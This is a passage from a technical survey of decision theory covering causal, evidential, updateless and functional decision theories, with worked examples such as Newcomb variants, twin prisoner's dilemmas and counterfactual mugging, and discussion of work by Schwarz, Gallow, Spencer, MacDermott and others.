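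Demski also considers what he calls "nosy neighbor" values, which apply equally to what the AI would have done in the other world. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 0.5 · 200 = 100, while making what humans value in each is still worth 95. An updateless AI would make rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

To prevent this, Demski treats the two possible sets of values as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback. In the example, no policy is better for both parties than the fallback, so the AI can follow the fallback and make what humans value.

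Demski describes his proposal as compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, unlike Garrabrant's. No other policy would be better for both parties, so by the complete class theorem the chosen policy maximises expected utility for some prior. In the example, this prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 (about 47%) instead of 50%, which makes rainbows everywhere worth no more than following the fallback.

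But the fair prior depends on the fallback and on which policies are available. An AI that used the method on several problems could act on a different prior in each, just as Alice and Bob seem to give Alice more weight when California is a possibility. Each choice would maximise expected utility for some prior, but there might be no single prior that fits them all.

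## Can causal decision theory carry out its own best plan?

An agent who obeys the independence axiom and revises her beliefs by conditioning can still abandon a plan she judged best. This can happen to an agent who follows causal decision theory when someone has predicted her choices, even if all she learns between choices is what she has done. In that case, no outside information can explain why she changes her mind, so any conflict between her plan and her choices must come from causal decision theory itself.

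### Three tests of a plan

In 2021 Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguished three properties that a plan can have:

- It is choosable if the agent could rationally pick it when her options are whole plans.
- It is implementable if, at each point, she could rationally choose the act that the plan specifies for that point.
- Its continuation stays choosable if, once she has carried out part of it, she could still rationally choose the rest as a plan.

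A plan here is a proposition that specifies an act for each choice point. Since the agent observes nothing between choice points, the plan is a simple conjunction of acts, and the problems with conditionals that Huttegger and Rothfus address don't arise.

When an agent's choice is evidence about a prediction, her beliefs change as she makes up her mind. Schwarz therefore holds that she may choose an option only if it is ratifiable, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility once she is certain of choosing it. Under the permissive version of the theory, she may choose any ratifiable option. Schwarz prefers the best-equilibrium version, under which she may choose only the best of these, valuing each on the beliefs she would have if she chose it.

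### When planning ahead costs money

Schwarz offers a counterexample to the plausible claim that every choosable plan should be implementable. The case, Newcomb Insurance With A Coin, adapts a problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In the first stage, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with different prizes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take one box, and nothing otherwise. She can take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees a deliberate choice but can't foresee how the coin lands.

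In the second stage, before the opaque box is opened, she must bet on whether the predictor foresaw how many boxes she took. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. For the coin, the table gives averages:

| Plan | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted | Value if she is certain of it | Best alternative on the same beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
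| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $125 | $175 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 | $175 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 | $75 |
| Toss, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 | $25 | $75 |
| Toss, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 | $75 | $75 |

If she is certain she will take one box, she is also certain the predictor expected it, so only the first column of payoffs matters. If she is certain she will toss the coin, she thinks both predictions are equally likely. Only the last plan is at least as good as every alternative, so it is the only choosable one.

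Now suppose she makes the two choices separately. After deliberately taking one box or both, she is certain that the predictor was right, and bets "right". After a toss, she thinks the predictor has an even chance of being right, and bets "wrong". In the first stage she therefore compares three sequences, each made up of a choice and the bet that follows it. If she is certain of taking one box, the sequences that start with taking one box and with tossing are each worth $125, and the one that starts with taking both is worth $25, so taking one box is ratifiable. Similar calculations show that taking both boxes and tossing are also ratifiable, with values of $25 and $75 respectively. A best-equilibrium agent takes one box, bets that the predictor was right, and wins $125. The only plan she could have chosen in advance is worth $50 less.

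Before the usual Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay for a contract that binds her to take one box. In this case, she does better if she can't bind herself. Schwarz explains that the extra control lets her make the best of whatever the box contains, but also makes it less likely that the box is full. If the $100 is there, the plan and the sequence both bring $125 on average. If it isn't, the plan brings $25 and the sequence loses $75. But someone who can choose a whole plan can't settle on taking one box, because taking both and betting "wrong" would then look better. Anyone who expects choosable plans to be implementable overlooks such cases, where being able to choose a plan is a sign of worse options.

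Ranking plans instead by their expected utility on the agent's current beliefs, whether or not she could rationally choose them, doesn't restore consistency. An agent who expects to take one box values "both boxes, bet 'wrong'" at $175. If she starts to carry it out, she learns that she has taken both boxes, and she then values the plan at −$25.

### What the permissive version preserves

Schwarz proves that under permissive theory, the continuation of a choosable plan always stays choosable. The proof uses a formula for expected utility of the same form as Joyce's, with plans as the options. Schwarz needs two assumptions about the supposition function:

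- No backtracking: when the agent is certain of her earlier acts, supposing that she does something different later leaves those earlier acts in place.
- Similarity: if A is certain on the supposition that B, then supposing B gives everything the same probability as supposing A and B together.

For a plan with two acts, "A₁, then A₂", the proof goes as follows:

1. If the plan is ratifiable, then on the beliefs she would have if she were certain of it, it is at least as good as "A₁, then B₂" for any alternative B₂.
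2. By the first assumption, supposing B₂ leaves A₁ in place.
3. By the second, supposing B₂ alone therefore gives the same probabilities as supposing "A₁, then B₂". The same holds for A₂.
4. So A₂ is at least as good as B₂ on those beliefs. They are also the beliefs she will have once she has done A₁ and is certain of doing A₂, provided she has learned nothing else. If her values haven't changed either, A₂ is ratifiable.

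Neither assumption follows from Joyce's three requirements on supposition (coherence, certainty and regularity). An agent who includes plans among the propositions she ranks could therefore satisfy the axioms of his theorem and still lack this form of consistency.

Best-equilibrium theory does not preserve continuations, even under both assumptions. In Schwarz's Two Buttons, the agent may press one button and then another. An infallible predictor has wired the buttons based on its prediction of what she will do. If it predicted that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If it predicted anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

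| Plan | "Only the first" predicted | Anything else predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | $12 | $10 |
| Press only the first | $12 | $0 |
| Press only the second | $12 | $0 |
| Press neither | $15 | $0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. If she were certain of pressing only the first button, she would prefer to press neither and get $15. But once she has pressed the first, pressing neither is no longer possible. Stopping is now ratifiable and worth $12, while pressing the second is worth $10. A best-equilibrium agent therefore stops, although the only plan she could have chosen at the start was to press both.

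Schwarz doubts that this form of consistency matters much. If carrying out a plan would be irrational, there is little reason to expect the agent's attitude towards the rest of it to stay the same as she carries it out. It matters more whether she can rationally carry out the plan. In the permissive version, this requires further assumptions. One is that she always knows what she would do later if she made a given choice now. This can fail if two later options would be equally good. Supposing that she makes the earlier choice then amounts to supposing that she follows one of two plans, and this could have a higher expected utility than either plan. Schwarz calls such cases bizarre. In all other cases, permissive theory makes every choosable plan implementable if we also assume that an agent who is certain she will do A₁ and then A₂ is certain of A₂ on the supposition that she does A₁. This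 further assumption is debatable.

The permissive version may also allow a sure loss. Schwarz discusses another of Ahmed's problems in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs $1 if a reliable predictor expected it and earns $1 if not. Afterwards the agent may bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. If she is certain that she will press and then bet, she expects to lose $0.50. Not pressing seems worse, because the prediction would be wrong and she would lose $1.50 on the bet. Pressing is therefore ratifiable, and the permissive version allows it. Under the best-equilibrium version, she doesn't press and wins $0.50 on the bet.

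Whether pressing is ratifiable depends on what the agent believes when she supposes that she doesn't press. If she is certain that the predictor expected her to press, she might still believe this under that supposition. She would then decline the bet and lose nothing, so pressing would not be ratifiable.

### Paying to switch boxes

*Escaping the Cycle* (Gallow 2022) presents a case that is harder for both versions. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has left empty the box it expects her to end up with, put $100 in the next box in the cycle A, B, C, A, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that. After she has picked, an assistant offers to swap her box for the next one in the cycle, at a price of $60.

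Suppose she picked A. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and each of the two possible errors has a 10% chance. If a is her probability of keeping A, keeping it is worth 70a − 70 and switching is worth 70a − 60. Switching is $10 better whatever a is, so a causal agent pays to switch. The same happens if she starts with B or C. The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so her average loss is $60. She could have had the same contents for free by picking that box first and keeping it.

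Without the fee, a causal agent offered only two of the boxes takes B over A, C over B and A over C. These choices form a cycle, but they don't violate the transitivity that Joyce's theorem requires. If a, b and c are her probabilities of taking each box when all three are available, the values of A, B and C are 70(c − b), 70(a − c) and 70(b − a). At any one time she ranks the boxes by these three numbers, so that ranking can't be cyclic. The cycle appears because removing a box changes her beliefs about what she will do, and Joyce's axioms don't connect rankings she holds at different times on different beliefs. Gallow similarly argues that choosing between A and B is a different problem when C is also available, because C then gives her an indirect reason to prefer A to B.

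Gallow accepts the $60 loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which individually rational choices together leave everyone worse off. Here the parties are the agent's earlier and later selves, who can't bind each other. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the two selves want the same thing, and that no such tragedy can arise between parties who all want the same thing.

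The objection is too general. *An argument against causal decision theory* (Spencer 2021) describes two selves with the same goal but different beliefs, because the later self knows what the earlier one chose. One available sequence of choices guarantees a gain of $25. But at each step, the self who is choosing expects more from a different choice, whatever the other self chooses. Together they are certain to lose $15, and Spencer thinks that both choose rationally.

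In Gallow's case, however, Schwarz thinks that both selves favour switching. The agent can't change the prediction about whether she will switch, and switching is better either way. He blames the set-up, as causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is infallible, an agent who will keep her first box finds nothing in it, and one who will switch has first picked the box with the bill. This defence is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, because the three boxes together always hold the same amounts, so a causal agent has as much money available as anyone else. She pays $60 for a box she could have picked at the start.

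If the agent chooses among whole plans, no plan is ratifiable. Her only stable state is to be equally undecided between the three plans of picking a box and keeping it. Schwarz regards these plans as weakly acceptable, since the agent could rationally end up following one of them. Once she has picked a box, however, keeping it is no longer acceptable. This doesn't worry Schwarz, but the case needs a predictor that can foresee which box she will pick even when no first choice is rational. Without one, Schwarz writes, the case seems to end in paradox, because keeping her box would then be best, which would make a rational first choice possible after all.

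### Treating whole plans as options

Another of Spencer's examples has led to a version of causal theory that evaluates plans. The example relies on his Guaranteed Principle, which says that a rational agent who cares only about money always prefers a decision in which some option is sure to yield a given sum over one in which every option yields less. The idea is that extra options can't harm someone who will choose rationally among them.

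In Room 1 the agent gets $35. In Room 2 she may take an envelope containing $40, or one of two boxes, A and B. A predictor called the Frustrater has put $100 in B if it expected her to take A, and $100 in A if it expected her to take B. If it expected her to take the envelope, it has put $50 in each box. The principle implies that she should prefer Room 2.

A causal agent in Room 2 never takes the envelope, because the boxes contain $100 between them and so at least one always has an expected value of $50 or more. Before choosing a room, however, she foresees that in Room 2 she would take a box and that it would probably be empty. If the Frustrater predicts almost perfectly, Room 2 is worth close to nothing to her, so she enters Room 1.

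This calculation uses her expectation of what she will do in Room 2. Joyce's version of the theory uses imaging, and it is unclear how she should divide the shifted probability between the boxes when she images on entering Room 2. In a footnote, Spencer considers splitting it equally. Room 2 then looks better the less likely she thinks she is to enter it. With an almost perfect Frustrater, she is indifferent between the rooms if she thinks she has a 30% chance of entering Room 2, since 0.3 · 0 + 0.7 · 50 = $35, but the principle rules out indifference too.

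Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, attributes the conflict to a difference in how causal theorists value present and future acts. His version values them in the same way and satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem. If the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, the plan "enter Room 2 and take A" is worth $50, "enter Room 2 and take the envelope" is worth $40, and "enter Room 1" is worth $35, so under his version she enters Room 2. She then takes a box, which satisfies the principle, but the box is almost always empty, so she usually ends up $35 poorer than if she had entered Room 1. Rothfus also shows that valuing present and future acts in the same way does not always satisfy the principle.

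A Joyce-style representation theorem still applies to plans, because "I enter Room 2 and take A" is a proposition like any other. It is less clear whether that plan is an option. Spencer concedes that the conflict would disappear if agents could choose whole sequences of acts, but denies that they can, and cites Joyce's 1999 book in support. At the door, the agent can only choose a room. To use the theorem to choose between plans, we have to give up the view that an agent's options are limited to what she can do now.

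### Treating policies as causes

Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a policy-based causal decision theory for AI systems. An AI is much more likely than a person to encounter copies of itself, or others who can read its source code. Barnett adopts Joyce's account of a decision problem, but calculates causal probabilities with graphs of the kind Judea Pearl developed. Each node stands for a variable, and arrows run from causes to effects. To suppose an act, we set its node to the chosen value and work out the effects.

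The policy-based theory gives the policy its own node. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this node to both the act and the prediction. Setting the act then leaves the prediction unchanged, but setting the policy changes both, so the agent adopts the policy of taking one box. This theory needs an account of what a policy node represents and when the policy comes into existence, because a policy the agent acquires after the prediction can't have caused it.

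Barnett writes that we can translate a problem in Pearl's framework into Joyce's, and back again. A Joyce-style representation could therefore cover propositions such as "my policy is to take one box", with intervention on the policy node as the method of supposing. Halpern and Piermont's theorem may suit the theory even better, since it already applies to rankings of interventions. However, the agent has to refuse to condition on some of her observations. Barnett defends this as necessary if she is to take predictors and simulations into account, and as an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances. But the ranking that guides her later acts is then not the one she would have after updating.

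In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described agents who follow standard decision theory into disastrous sequences of acts because they can't bind themselves to better ones. They argued that such a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Christopher Meacham shows that this defence has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it.

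Gallow's defence of paying to switch is of the same kind, so it is open to the same challenge. It may also prove too much. A naive chooser who violates independence could avoid being money-pumped if she could bind herself to her plan, so on this defence her losses would not count against her either.

Meacham's own theory, cohesive expected utility, assesses an act by whether the agent would have wanted to commit to it at some earlier point, which may be hypothetical. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) counts his proposal among the forerunners of functional decision theory, a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory. Joyce's axioms could apply to the agent's ranking of policies at that earlier point, but her present preferences would then no longer determine what she should do. If the earlier point is hypothetical, we would also have to work out a ranking that she may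 never have had.

### Changing what the agent believes about herself

Cooper and colleagues keep the causal rule but change the agent's beliefs about where she is, so that she may think she is part of the prediction. One of their examples shows how much this achieves. Dorothea and her twin Theodora are caught robbing a bank, and each must cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only Theodora defects.

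Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time, she simulated Dorothea three times and did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore act as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and give probability 6/7 to being a simulation. A causal calculation then makes three policies ratifiable. Before any of this, the expected utility of a policy is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives:

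| Probability of cooperating | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best, and the middle one is the worst. Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with these beliefs accepts a policy exactly when ex ante utility doesn't slope upwards from it in any available direction. The slope is zero at the lowest point of a smooth curve, so an agent who expects to follow the worst policy sees no reason to change it.

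Some forms of dependence don't match any fixed number of simulations, for example when F contains a square root. For any smooth dependence, Cooper and colleagues instead weight each part of the world by how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy, and obtain the same result. Without smoothness, they prove that the approach can fail for any reasonable beliefs about location. Beliefs are reasonable in their sense if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of herself that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

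The approach also requires that the agent and her copies can randomise independently. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe offers on which causal agents lose money, and Cooper and colleagues adapt one of them. In the adapted version, an agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes, which a predictor filled after running a simulation of her. If the simulation bought a box, the predictor put $3 in the other one. If it bought neither, the predictor put $3 in a box at random. If the agent and the simulation always act alike, any box she buys is empty, so the best policy is to buy neither. But if she expects to follow that policy and might be the real agent, buying a box looks like paying $1 for an even chance of $3.

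The ex ante ranking of policies fits a Joyce-style representation. Cooper and colleagues define it by conditioning on the policy, so it ranks propositions about policies and its supposition function is evidential. The causal agent's ranking of actions fits less well. Her beliefs would have to cover propositions such as "I am one of the simulations", and they depend on which policy she expects to follow. Joyce's axioms could apply separately to her ranking under each policy, but they would not connect those rankings with one another. The method also doesn't determine unique beliefs about her location, since infinitely many ways of weighting the parts of the world support the same policies.

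## Which counterfactuals does a policy need?

An agent who ranks policies by expected utility needs to know how likely each outcome would be if she had each policy. In Joyce's theorem, a supposition function supplies these probabilities, and there are at least three ways she could suppose that she has a policy. She could intervene on her policy in a causal model, changing the policy and whatever it causes. She could condition on having the policy, treating it as news. Or she could suppose that the algorithm she runs has a different output wherever it runs. All three methods can favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree when the agent faces a copy of herself.

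### Putting the policy in the graph

To compare these methods, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use causal graphs that have a separate node for the agent's decision rule, much as Barnett's have one for her policy. (If she has only one decision to make, her decision rule is her policy.) In Newcomb's problem the arrows form two chains:

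- decision rule → action → payoff
- decision rule → prediction method → prediction → payoff

The decision rule determines the action, and the prediction method determines the prediction. An arrow runs from the rule to the method because an accurate predictor's method has to fit the agent. There is no arrow from the action to the prediction because the prediction is made before the action.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and consider the policy of taking one box. If we condition on the policy, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the policy is worth $990,000. If we intervene on the policy, everything that depends on it changes, including the prediction, so its value is again $990,000. Supposing a different output for the agent's algorithm gives the same value, because the prediction changes with the output. Only intervening on the action gives a different value,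 the usual $1,000,000p, where p is the causal agent's probability that the million is there.

The methods disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents with identical source code sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. In the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The shared code determines both policies, so neither policy causes the other. Let q be one agent's probability that her twin cooperates.

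| How we suppose the policy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Intervene on the agent's own policy | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Change the algorithm's output everywhere | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An ordinary physical intervention changes how the code works in one room and leaves the twin alone, so defecting is $1,000 better whatever q is. To get cooperation from an intervention, we have to change what the code does in every room. MacDermott et al. call a graph with a node for what the code does in every room a logical-causal model.

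### Six decision theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by how they suppose an option and by whether they are updateful or updateless. This gives six theories, whose verdicts on three problems are:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
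| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the version with transparent boxes, the agent sees a full box before choosing, and the graph has an extra arrow from the prediction to the action. Once an updateful agent conditions on the full box, she can learn nothing more about the prediction from her action, so all three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes. The updateless theories don't condition on the full box, so the prediction still varies with the decision rule. Evaluating whole decision rules does not by itself lead an agent to take one box, because she would still take both if she conditioned on the full box.

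Updateless evidential and updateless causal theory agree about both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the decision rule causes the prediction. They disagree about the twins, because the agent's policy is evidence of her twin's policy but doesn't cause it.

The graphs also show why a predictor should respond to a policy instead of an action. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor is supposed to fill the second box exactly when the agent will take only that box. An agent whose policy is to take only the second box when it is empty, and both boxes when it is full, makes every prediction false. The action and the prediction would each have to influence the other, and causal graphs do not allow such loops. There is no loop if the prediction depends on the policy instead.

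Whether an updateless causal agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor examined. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a researcher who holds a copy of an AI agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent's present policy can't affect a copy made earlier, so an updateless causal agent treats the probability r of release as fixed. It values paying at −$100r million and refusing at −$150r million, so it pays. If it instead supposed that its algorithm refuses wherever it runs, it would conclude that the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. For the same reason, an updateless causal agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the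 predictor had read the source code behind the agent's policy.

### Supposing a different output

Under functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of her decision function would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. An agent who supposes that her function has a different output must therefore suppose the same change in every accurate prediction of it. In their preferred version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy this way. They borrow Joyce's representation theorem because, they say, it leaves the treatment of hypotheticals as a "free parameter".

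A function's output is a logical fact, so if the agent's function returns "cooperate", supposing that it returns "defect" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of which counterpossibles are true. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they do not know how to define one. They instead assume that the agent already has a graph of how logical facts affect everything else, and say that discovering such a graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

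Soares and Fallenstein explain why the obvious definitions of these counterfactuals fail. Conditioning on an output is undefined if the agent is certain it won't produce that output. Adding a little uncertainty makes the probabilities defined but can make them misleading. Suppose an agent will take the best action only if cosmic rays strike its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset. This makes the action look worse, even though the damage is no reason to avoid it.

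Another approach goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some policy leads to each one, and returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. But in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose "low", "medium" and "high" are worth 1, 2 and 3, and a program always returns "low". We can prove that the program does not return "medium", so we can also prove that if it returns "medium", the outcome is worth 3. The procedure may therefore recommend "medium".

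The procedure avoids this problem when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would choose such a policy, contradicting the proof. But it still needs a proof of what each policy leads to, and there may be no such proof when outcomes depend on chance.

A graph of logical connections would avoid the false implications, but to draw it we would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. We would also need to handle partial dependence, as with an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms.

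Two Alignment Forum posts address these problems differently. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define a logical counterpart of a causal intervention that acts on a "logical causal graph". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* abandons logical counterfactuals. It starts from the causal agent's choice and treats two algorithms as equivalent only if someone can actually construct the equivalence.

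### Is conditioning on the policy good enough?

The methods also differ in the evidence they need. According to MacDermott and colleagues, an evidential agent can learn the probabilities by watching similar agents face the same problem. A causal agent needs something like a randomised trial, and an updateless causal agent needs one that assigns decision rules at random. Functional decision theory requires knowing the effect of changing an algorithm's output everywhere, and nobody has described an experiment, even in principle, that would measure this. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute for it.

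The usual objection to evidential theory is that it recommends paying to manage the news. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the investor perfectly. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the investor will pay, or there is a scandal and the investor will refuse. If the investor is an updateful evidential agent and receives the letter, it thinks paying would show there is no scandal. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays.

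*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a similar case to distinguish functional from evidential theory, but it distinguishes functional theory only from the updateful version. Before any letter arrives, the policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 · 100 + 0.004 · 150 = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 · 150 = $0.6 million for the policy of refusing. The policy is evidence about when the letter arrives but not about the scandal, so an updateless evidential agent refuses.

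Problems remain if something outside the agent influences which policy she has. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Armendt's story about harmless smoking, the gene is replaced by a lesion that gives people a 99% chance of cancer, compared with 1% for everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer $1,000,000. An agent who conditions on her policy will refrain if a policy of smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points. An agent who intervenes on her policy, physically or logically, smokes. Evidential theorists can reply that someone who already knows how much she wants to smoke learns nothing about the lesion from her policy. MacDermott and colleagues point out that philosophers question whether the problem is well defined. Conditioning is a good substitute only if we can dismiss such cases.

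### When is a problem formally causal?

A formalism by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, makes it possible to compare these theories without first defining logical counterfactuals. A decision problem in this formalism has:

- a set of possible outcomes, each of which describes everything that happens, with a loss for each;
- a set of policies;
- for each policy, the set of outcomes consistent with it, in which the agent does nothing that the policy rules out;
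- for each policy, a probability distribution over the outcomes consistent with it.

Each policy has a distribution, which is its counterfactual, and the best policy has the lowest expected loss. Kosoy calls a problem formally causal if any two policies give the same probability to every event that is consistent with both. Two policies about umbrellas that differ only in what they do when rain is forecast meet this condition, because a sunny day is equally likely under both.

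In counterfactual mugging, an outcome can be consistent with two policies but have a different probability under each. "The coin lands heads and Omega gives the agent $10,000" is consistent with both paying on tails and refusing on tails, since the agent does neither when the coin lands heads. But its probability is 1/2 under the policy of paying and 0 under the policy of refusing.

Newcomb's problem meets the condition trivially, because no outcome is consistent with both taking one box and taking two. A problem can therefore be formally causal even though causal theorists disagree with the counterfactuals in it. To represent their view, Kosoy uses a distribution that depends on two policies, the agent's actual policy and the one she supposes. The actual policy determines what is in the box, and the supposed policy determines how many boxes she takes. The agent then averages over her beliefs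 about which policy she has. If the distribution depends only on the supposed policy, causal and functional theory agree in every formally causal problem. Evidential theory also agrees with functional theory in these problems when we can write them as decision trees.

Kosoy's own theory starts from a set of probability distributions that are not labeled by policy. The agent evaluates a policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, counting only losses in outcomes consistent with the policy. In counterfactual mugging, let the loss be the amount by which the agent falls short of $10,000, and let the set contain the two distributions above. Under the distribution in which Omega expects payment, the paying policy has a loss of 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 10,100 = 5,050. Under the distribution in which Omega expects refusal, its loss is 1/2 · 10,000 = 5,000, because refusing on tails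 is inconsistent with the policy and doesn't count. The paying policy is therefore assigned the higher loss, 5,050. By the same method, the refusing policy has a loss of 10,000, so the agent pays.

Kosoy proves that this theory agrees with functional decision theory in a wide class of problems if they repeat often enough. It can go wrong if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. The agent also has to calculate with worst cases, like the one that Aryal and colleagues tested. Adding a constant to every loss can change the agent's choice.

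### When causal credences become evidential

Some philosophers want a causal agent to take into account what she will learn by acting. Andy Egan argued in 2007 that she should evaluate an act using the causal beliefs she would have after doing it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds numbers to his example of someone deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but ruins their aim. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. Shooting and missing is worth −30, shooting and hitting is worth 10, and not shooting is worth 0.

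Shooting is worth 0.2 · (−30) + 0.8 · 10 = 2 on her initial beliefs, so standard causal theory favours it. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2/3 · (−30) + 1/3 · 10 ≈ −16.7 on the beliefs she would have after shooting. Egan thinks she should not shoot.

Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, develops a result from 1978 that undermines this compromise. Write a ↪ s for "if I did a, s would be the case". The result assumes that if the agent does a, then a ↪ s is true exactly when s is true. The proof is short:

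1. By the definition of conditional probability, P(a ↪ s | a) = P((a ↪ s) & a) / P(a).
2. By the assumption, "(a ↪ s) & a" is true exactly when "s & a" is true.
3. So P(a ↪ s | a) = P(s & a) / P(a) = P(s | a).

The causal credence becomes the evidential one. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent gives the million a probability of 0.5 on the supposition that she takes one box, and this becomes 0.99, the evidential agent's probability. Egan wanted a theory on which the agent takes both boxes and doesn't shoot, but under his rule she takes one box, as she does under evidential theory.

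David Lewis objected to this treatment of conditionals. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it seems wrong that exactly one of "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true. His version of causal theory uses conditionals about chances, such as "if I tossed it, the chance of heads would be 1/2". Fusco proves that the same collapse occurs in this version too. She suggests that causal theorists reply by denying that an agent learns about these conditionals by conditioning on her act. If the agent is sure that an act would make the chance of s equal to 0.1, then after acting she should believe s to degree 0.1, even if conditioning gives a different value. Fusco does not claim to have fully defended this reply.

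The proof also works if a is a policy, and it does not require ↪ to be causal. An updateless causal agent who evaluated each policy on the beliefs she would have after adopting it would therefore cooperate with her twin. So would an agent who used logical counterfactuals, if those counterfactuals met the same assumption. But the result applies only when the agent conditions on the same option that she supposes. It does not apply when she is certain of taking one box and asks what would happen if she took both, the comparison that decides whether an option is ratifiable. Causal theory therefore remains distinct as long as the agent compares all her options on the same beliefs.

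### Measuring decision theories by their results

We could instead choose a theory by how well off it makes people. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposed a way to measure this. The model represents a population of agents, with variables for the decision theory each agent follows and for her beliefs. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made everyone follow it.

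Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, which tells an agent to maximise the utility she herself would get from an act. The causal theory in this model uses the population average instead. Suppose smoking makes 60% of people better off and 40% worse off. If everyone followed the causal theory with accurate beliefs, everyone would smoke and 40% would be worse off. Under the personal theory, only those who benefited would smoke.

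The proofs rest on two assumptions. The agents' beliefs must be correct in the respects that their theory uses, and the theory they follow must affect their utility only through their acts. Given both, Sjölander proves that:

- causal theory does at least as well as any theory that recommends the same act to everyone, including evidential theory;
- personal theory does at least as well as any theory at all.

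The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because correct beliefs here mean that each agent knows exactly what utility each act would bring her.

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption, because an agent's decision theory can affect the prediction directly. Sjölander compares how likely the predictor is to expect two boxes when everyone follows causal theory with how likely it is to do so when everyone follows evidential theory. Causal theory does better only if the difference between these probabilities is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, evidential theory does better if the difference exceeds 0.1 percentage points.

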